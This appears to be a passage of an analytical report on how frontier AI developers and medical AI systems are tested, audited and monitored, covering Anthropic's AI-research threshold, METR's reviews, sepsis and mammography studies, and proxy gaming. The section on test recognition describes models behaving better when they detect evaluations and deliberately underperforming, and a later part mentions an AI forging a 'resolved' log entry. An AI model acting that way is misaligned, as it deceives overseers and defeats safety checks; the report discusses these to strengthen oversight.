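| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A public model significantly more capable than any already analysed, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | 6 months between risk reports | Required if a model crosses the AI-research threshold and the public report has significant redactions | Planned safeguards and public reporting, with a pause only in some circumstances |
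| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a large jump in an AI agent's abilities, or a significant change in how people can use a model | None fixed | When OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Regular tests of the most powerful models, and tests of any model with an exceptional jump in ability | None fixed | Optional | An internal body must approve the safety case before general release |
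| EU Code (July 2025) | A release, or a change or incident that undermines the case for a model's safety | 6 months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Required by default, with exceptions | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |

Most of these triggers depend on words such as "significantly", and the developer is the first to decide whether they apply. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model, starting when the company determines that the model is riskier, not when employees begin using it. A regulator could make such triggers less open to interpretation by agreeing in advance which changes need a new assessment, as happens with some medical devices.

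The EU Code also leaves the first judgment to the developer, but the developer must send its reports to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law, so a late or careless assessment could lead to a penalty that a voluntary framework doesn't impose.

### Anthropic's move from compute to the calendar

All three companies began with triggers based on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of the methods. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling. Anthropic planned tests at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Both also planned to test after every three months of further training on an existing model. The versions in the table no longer use a compute multiple.

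Anthropic extended its time limit from three months to six in October 2024. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test frequently at the expense of testing more thoroughly and developing better methods. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and said the extra time had improved the results.

In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this rule with risk reports every three to six months, plus the off-schedule analyses in the table. The reports do not have to coincide with model releases. Since July, a report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says it made this change because it wants the reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model, which is harder if staff have to add last-minute developments.

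Unlike a compute rule, a calendar rule doesn't trigger testing sooner when AI progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, and the fourfold trigger is reached in 3.8 months. A six-month limit would then allow effective compute to grow ninefold instead of threefold before testing is due. The off-schedule analyses can fill this gap, but only if Anthropic decides that a new model is different enough to need one.

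Version 3.0 also changed what happens when safeguards are not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. That commitment was a guardrail, because no benefit from a new model could make up for a missing safeguard. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations alone.

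### Measuring the speed of AI research

The most important test of the new policy so far concerns AI research. Models that help build their successors could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability, so Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

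Ordinary capability tests had become less useful for deciding whether a model crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than the company would like. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still considered the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

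Anthropic therefore also relied on measures of how much AI was helping its staff. The evidence in its February risk report, as METR describes it, included internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of employees. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked for basic details of a staff survey, including the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering.

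Even accurate answers about productivity would not show how fast the models were improving. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a gain of roughly that size might only double the pace of progress.

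In the ninefold example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to contribute the other factor of 27, which is three years' worth of improvement in one year. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI help doesn't increase. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output requires nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine for the start of the acceleration and puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This simple model has uncertain inputs and shows only that the polls are compatible with a doubling.

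### METR's November assessment

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. The team also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models to try them.

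Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores on this scale began rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

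The choice of models also affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only public releases could have attributed the change to a single jump in ability. A retest trigger that depends on public launches would also miss internal models.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplied 80% of the additional 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's threshold requires the total pace to double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase but not necessarily all of it. An acceleration of 1.9 falls just short.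 Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Whether the pace has doubled depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with that of the preceding year and a half, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. If models had gained 10 points a year on average but 12 a year in their best sustained period, a current gain of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best.

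Statistical uncertainty is also a problem, as it is for guardrails in A/B tests. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so a company can't prove either that its pace has doubled or that it hasn't. For an early warning, it makes more sense to require proof that the pace has not doubled, because waiting for conclusive evidence of doubling defeats the purpose. Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

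### What the August report left out

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

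METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

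METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is partly commercial, but it also has some merit on safety grounds, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to detect.

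In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic already had. On November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects.

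A threshold based on expectations can be triggered before the danger arrives, which helps when new safeguards take months to build. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and a company could use optimistic forecasts to delay a finding. In this case, by Anthropic's own account of the evidence, the forecast led to an earlier finding.

When a model meets the threshold, outside review becomes compulsory for any risk report that covers it and has significant redactions. Meeting the threshold also calls for the safeguards in Anthropic's plan, such as analysing comprehensive logs of its internal AI development for security threats and signs of misbehaviour, but it does not require the company to stop.

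### When a model recognises the test

Thresholds for dangerous abilities and behaviour depend on tests that measure how a model would act in real use. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Their written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a scenario looks artificial, and researchers have asked models whether a conversation comes from a test or real use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell the difference much better than chance, though not as well as people.

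A model may notice a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic looked for such a change in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal signals associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 also raises the possibility that test awareness weakens alignment assessments.

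Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 0.5% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 4% of the cases it does not. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer measures a rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4%, or 1.2%. The model passes a guardrail of 2%, although its rate in real use is 4%. If the next version recognises 95% of the tests but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to about 0.7% while the rate in real use stays at 4%.

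The developer needs evidence from real use, such as a random sample of the work that AI agents do inside the company, because running the same tests more often would only repeat the same error. If the misbehaviour rate in that sample is well above the rate in tests, that should trigger new tests and a review of the old ones. Pre-release checks are still worthwhile because they catch problems that a model doesn't hide, but passing them isn't enough reason to stop monitoring.

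In tests of ability, a model that deliberately underperforms could stay below a threshold it would otherwise cross. Developers can make this harder by training the model to do its best on similar tasks and by looking for sudden drops in performance compared with its predecessors.

### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism of company frameworks is that developers write their own limits, decide when they have reached them and can change them later. Anthropic revised the wording of its AI-research threshold in April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI were merely making up for a slowdown from other causes. This is reasonable, since the aim is to detect progress that feeds on itself. But Anthropic made the change four months before announcing that it had met the threshold, and the change would have been easier to trust if an outside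 body had authority over the wording.

Anthropic replies that the threshold has been difficult to define and that the policy has to change as it learns. It publishes each new version with a record of what changed, and the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Since April, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews, and the reviewers have needed its approval. These arrangements make changes visible and open to some scrutiny, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

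Anthropic defends dropping its general pause commitment by arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the AI-research threshold and it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind them. Both promises require evidence about other companies that may be hard to get, so they may rarely apply.

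The competition argument is a good reason to want common rules, but it also weakens the case for relying on voluntary frameworks. If competitive pressure can make a developer abandon a limit, the limit will be least dependable when competition is strongest.

Fixed intervals draw the opposite complaint, that the rule holds but is too slow. Under version 3.4, a report can be up to seven months out of date just before its successor appears, because it can describe models as of 30 days before publication and the next report may be six months away. Anthropic replies that rushed tests are worse tests, and its experience with the three-month rule supports this. A sensible compromise would be frequent automated checks, with a full assessment when they show a change. The EU Code has such a system, with lighter tests at points that the developer defines by time, computing power or stage of development.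 If a risk report is late, permission to use the model does not automatically end, as it would under a sunset clause.

### Grading outside audits

Outside reviews could address both complaints, but some involve much more scrutiny than others. Three of METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 differed in access and in publication rules. METR (2026) describes its September check of Claude Mythos 5.1, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out the terms of the October review.

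| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| AI research acceleration, November | 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

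The November assessment was much deeper than the others, and METR could tell readers where redactions affected its findings. Anthropic still controlled important parts of it. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

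In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A published level would let readers distinguish a ten-day check from an eleven-week investigation. It would also let regulators require a higher level as models become more dangerous, for example once a developer meets its AI-research threshold.

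Even when auditors get deeper access, the public still has to trust them, because auditors who see trade secrets usually can't publish them. METR said the redactions left the public relying on its judgment more than would be ideal. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish only whether it agreed. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic writes that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Those third parties would need the power to require access, since a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation when the findings become inconvenient.

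## Medical AI: checking test scores against patient outcomes

METR needed Anthropic's consent to study the company's research, but a hospital that buys a medical AI system can check it without asking the developer, because it has records of which patients fell ill. Many hospitals skip this check, and hundreds used the Epic Sepsis Model before any independent test of it had appeared. In Sweden, by contrast, a randomized trial compared AI-supported breast screening with ordinary screening in about 106,000 women and followed them for two years.

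### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model uses data from a patient's medical record to score the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and staff can get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and more than half of US hospitals use the company's records software. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes researchers who found in 2021 that nobody had published an independent validation of the model.

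Those researchers supplied one. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. With an alert threshold of 6, their figures give these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
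| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Alert burden is the natural counter-metric, because a hospital can catch more cases by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. The model did poorly on this too, raising alerts in 18% of stays. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

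A simple accuracy score would have hidden both problems. The model classified about 80% of the stays correctly, compared with about 93% for a model that never raised an alert.

Many of the 843 patients the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so there were 38 alerts for each patient the model could have helped. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and said staff might otherwise have missed those 183 patients. Catching them is a real benefit, but a hospital has to weigh it against the time spent on the other alerts.

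### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team measured 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already spotted.

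University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports on a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have helped most, it was 0.53, which is barely better than chance.

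Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Staff may have learned to ignore its alerts. At one major health system, they acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

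### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the project. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and a different type of model, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data.

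Three studies published in 2026 tested it:

| | Setting | AUC per hospital stay | AUC under a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four health systems, locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90, before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis |
| Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals, locally trained | 0.89 | 0.75, before the first order for a lactate test |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Three hospitals, not tuned | 0.86 | 0.62, grading predictions throughout the stay |

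The largest of them, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital visits and ran both versions on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and kept most of its accuracy on predictions made before clinicians had acted, which suggests that Epic had largely fixed the original fault. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found little or no loss of accuracy on predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but a clear loss on those made before orders for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

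Wong and colleagues found that with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital can't safely copy another's.

The 60% figure omits the 30% of Michigan sepsis cases that began within the first hour. The study excluded them because no blood count was available yet and Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have arrived so ill that no early warning was possible, but a hospital still needs another way to find them.

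The choice of what to grade matters as much as the choice of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) graded the same data in two ways. Grading each hospital stay once gave six false alerts for every true one, while grading the predictions hour by hour gave 24. A patient who triggers five false alerts counts as one error in the first method, but a nurse has to deal with all five. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the model's AUC further, to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been correct.

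The results of an outcome audit also depend on how the auditor defines the outcome. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and counted 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across these definitions.

None of the three studies tested whether the alerts save lives, which is why hospitals buy them. A prospective study at several sites provides some evidence that TREWS, a rival system from Johns Hopkins, lowers sepsis mortality. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the new Epic model, while more than 100 still used the original.

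### How the Swedish trial fitted its measures together

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested an AI system called Transpara, which scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and, for the riskier images, marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

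*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the immediate results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the follow-up.

| Measure | Role | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | Gain | 338 | 262 |
| Mammogram readings | Gain (fewer is better) | 61,248 | 109,692 |
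| False positives | Counter-metric | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | Outcome that must not worsen | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | Summary of detection | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. The two groups had almost the same number of false positives, women called back for further tests who turned out not to have cancer, so radiologists didn't find the extra cancers just by calling back more women.

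The outcome check is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. If the AI caused radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, more of the women screened with it should have returned with cancer within two years.

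Because the AI would save work, the researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers than under standard screening. As with the sycophancy guardrail in an A/B test, the whole confidence interval had to stay below this limit. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, and the interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers, because the 12% difference could easily be due to chance.

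The result was also close. By the usual formula for such intervals, two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82) would have put the upper end at about 21%, just over the margin. The best estimate is still a reduction, so this doesn't suggest that the AI is dangerous. But even 106,000 women were barely enough to rule out a 20% increase in such a rare outcome.

Waiting two years for interval cancers would have been risky if the AI performed poorly, so the trial also had an early guardrail. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in ordinary practice. The actual rate was 6.1. They also monitored the share of women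 called back throughout the trial, because a fall could have been an earlier sign of missed cancers.

### Why finding more cancers can mislead

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause a problem. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and the patient may have surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need. A more sensitive system can therefore raise the detection rate without making anyone healthier.

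The share of cancers found at screening has the same weakness. If all 76 extra cancers in the AI group had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, screening would have found 338 of 431 cancers, or 78%, compared with 74% in the control group. More than half of the reported rise to 80.5% could therefore have occurred without any reduction in interval cancers.

An older generation of detection software may have had this problem. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which it raised detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, by 34% without a matching rise for invasive cancers. The 34% increase was not statistically significant. The software also produced more false positives.

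MASAI's results look better. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless, than the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit. But 33 of the extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, so some overdiagnosis remains possible.

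The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that ordinary screening would have caught at the next visit. In that case, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round. If it doesn't, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation. The trial has not shown whether using AI in screening reduces deaths.

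It is also unclear how far the gains carry over to other programmes. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists two other prospective studies with smaller increases in detection, of 4% and 14%, but they used AI differently, and in one AI replaced a radiologist.

### When a validated system drifts

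A validation measures a system's performance with particular patients, equipment and working practices. If these change later, performance may change too, even though the software stays the same, an effect called drift.

The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients for whom the Epic model raised an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts were probably justified because the remaining patients were sicker, but a threshold chosen for the old mix of patients was now creating far more work than planned.

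The alert rate is a good trigger for retesting because a hospital can monitor it daily without knowing which patients have sepsis. Outcomes give better evidence but arrive later, especially in breast screening, where interval cancers take up to two years to appear. Dutta and colleagues checked the new sepsis model's accuracy every week for almost six months and found no drift. Clinicians did not see the scores during that study, so it could not detect drift caused by the alerts. Doctors who see alerts may order more tests and antibiotics. Both are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the model could appear more accurate because staff had acted on its warnings.

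Software updates can also make a validation out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. MASAI's results don't automatically apply to the newer version, even though it looks like an improvement, because the update changes which mammograms get a second reader.

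The MASAI researchers stored the mammograms so that they can run new versions of the software on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This is much cheaper than another trial, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Also, a developer that repeatedly tuned its software on the same images would eventually fit it to the peculiarities of those images.

### Approving changes before they happen

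The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires manufacturers to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This can discourage useful updates to AI systems that change often. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission.

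In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, such as retraining on images from a new scanner, and to set out a protocol for carrying it out. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and how users will learn about the update. The FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might interact.

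The manufacturer proposes the pass marks, and the FDA reviews them along with the rest of the plan. Suppose a mammography plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%, on a test set with 400 cancers. An update that finds 87% of the cancers fails, because the interval extends down to about 84%. An update that finds 90% meets the requirement, because the lower end is about 87%. The plan should have a similar requirement for false positives, or the manufacturer could pass by making the software flag more images.

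Manufacturers can't release an update under the plan if it fails its tests. They need a new submission for a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or for a change to the device's intended use, such as letting software cleared to assist radiologists read mammograms alone. They also generally need new approval to alter the plan itself, including to lower a pass mark after a disappointing result. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, can revise the thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

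A plan of this kind is useful only if its measures are good, and few cleared devices have public evidence about patient outcomes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only three summaries reported patient outcomes, and six reported data from randomized trials. Some manufacturers may have evidence that they left out of the summaries or gathered later. Most of the devices were cleared before the 2022 law, so few are likely to have had a change control plan at the time.

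### Utah's staged checks on AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah relaxes human checks as an AI system treats more patients. Since October 2026, the company Nolla Health has been allowed to have its AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), oversight has three stages:

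| Stage | What the physician does | What happens to an error the physician spots |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every decision afterwards | The patient may already have started treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | As in the second stage, if the case is in the sample |

The schedule puts the strictest checks where people know least about the system, but a small number of cases can't show that errors are rare. If the AI makes a mistake in 1% of cases, the chance that 50 randomly chosen cases contain no mistakes is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. For the first 100 patients, the chance is still 37%. It takes about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

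If a physician finds no errors in 50 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. After 500 cases without an error, that limit falls to about 0.6%, which is reassuring for minor mistakes. But a dangerous error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of affecting none of the first 500 patients.

These figures assume that the physician recognizes every mistake. If the physician notices only 70% of them, the chance that a sample of 50 appears to have no mistakes rises from 61% to 70%.

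A weekly sample is also slow to reveal drift. Suppose the physician checks 50 cases a week, and three errors in one week trigger a full review. At an error rate of 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. If the rate rose to 3%, the rule would miss the change in about four weeks out of five. Pooling four weeks and requiring six errors in 200 cases would keep false alarms about as rare and catch the change slightly more than half the time, but each result would take a month.

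A better sample would combine random cases with all the higher-risk ones, such as patients who have allergies or take several other medicines. The random cases are needed to estimate the overall error rate, because the higher-risk ones aren't typical. Someone would also have to contact patients a few months later to ask whether their acne had improved and whether they had had side effects, because reviewing decisions can't show whether the treatment worked.

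## Experiments that try to game layered scores

In some experiments, researchers deliberately inflate a score, which nobody was trying to do in the Swedish screening trial. They either train a model heavily to raise the score or tell an AI agent to get full marks without doing the task, then compare the score with a result they trust more.

The telephone company's support model illustrates three reasons a score can be open to gaming. If the company doesn't count customers who return with the same complaint, a measure is missing. If it counts them but gives them almost no weight, the measure is badly weighted. If the model can write "resolved" into the log itself, the score is forgeable. A counter-metric helps with a missing measure but does little about a forged log.

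### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. In its model, a robot acts on behalf of a human who values several features of the world, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another.

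One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system whose goal counts only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If it started with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of the others, the total could rise from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1.

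The harm is limited here because the omitted features fall only to zero. The theorem concerns features that can fall much further. Suppose total harm is 2^−x + 2^−y, where x and y are two features whose sum can't exceed 4, and the robot's goal counts only x:

| x (counted) | y (omitted) | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | 4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | 64.00 |

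Harm halves at first and then grows without limit, while the robot's own score rises at every step.

The theorem applies when the robot keeps optimising as far as it can, at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction makes the resulting state either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns relative to cost are enough to meet the last condition, as long as each feature contributes separately to value and cost and never becomes almost free.

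Under these conditions, the result holds whichever features the goal includes and however the robot optimises. A counter-metric measures one more feature, but a system that measures nineteen of twenty valued features is still incomplete. In practice, developers stop optimising at some point, so the theorem is better evidence about the direction in which optimisation pushes outcomes than about how much harm to expect.

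### Holding features still or updating the goal

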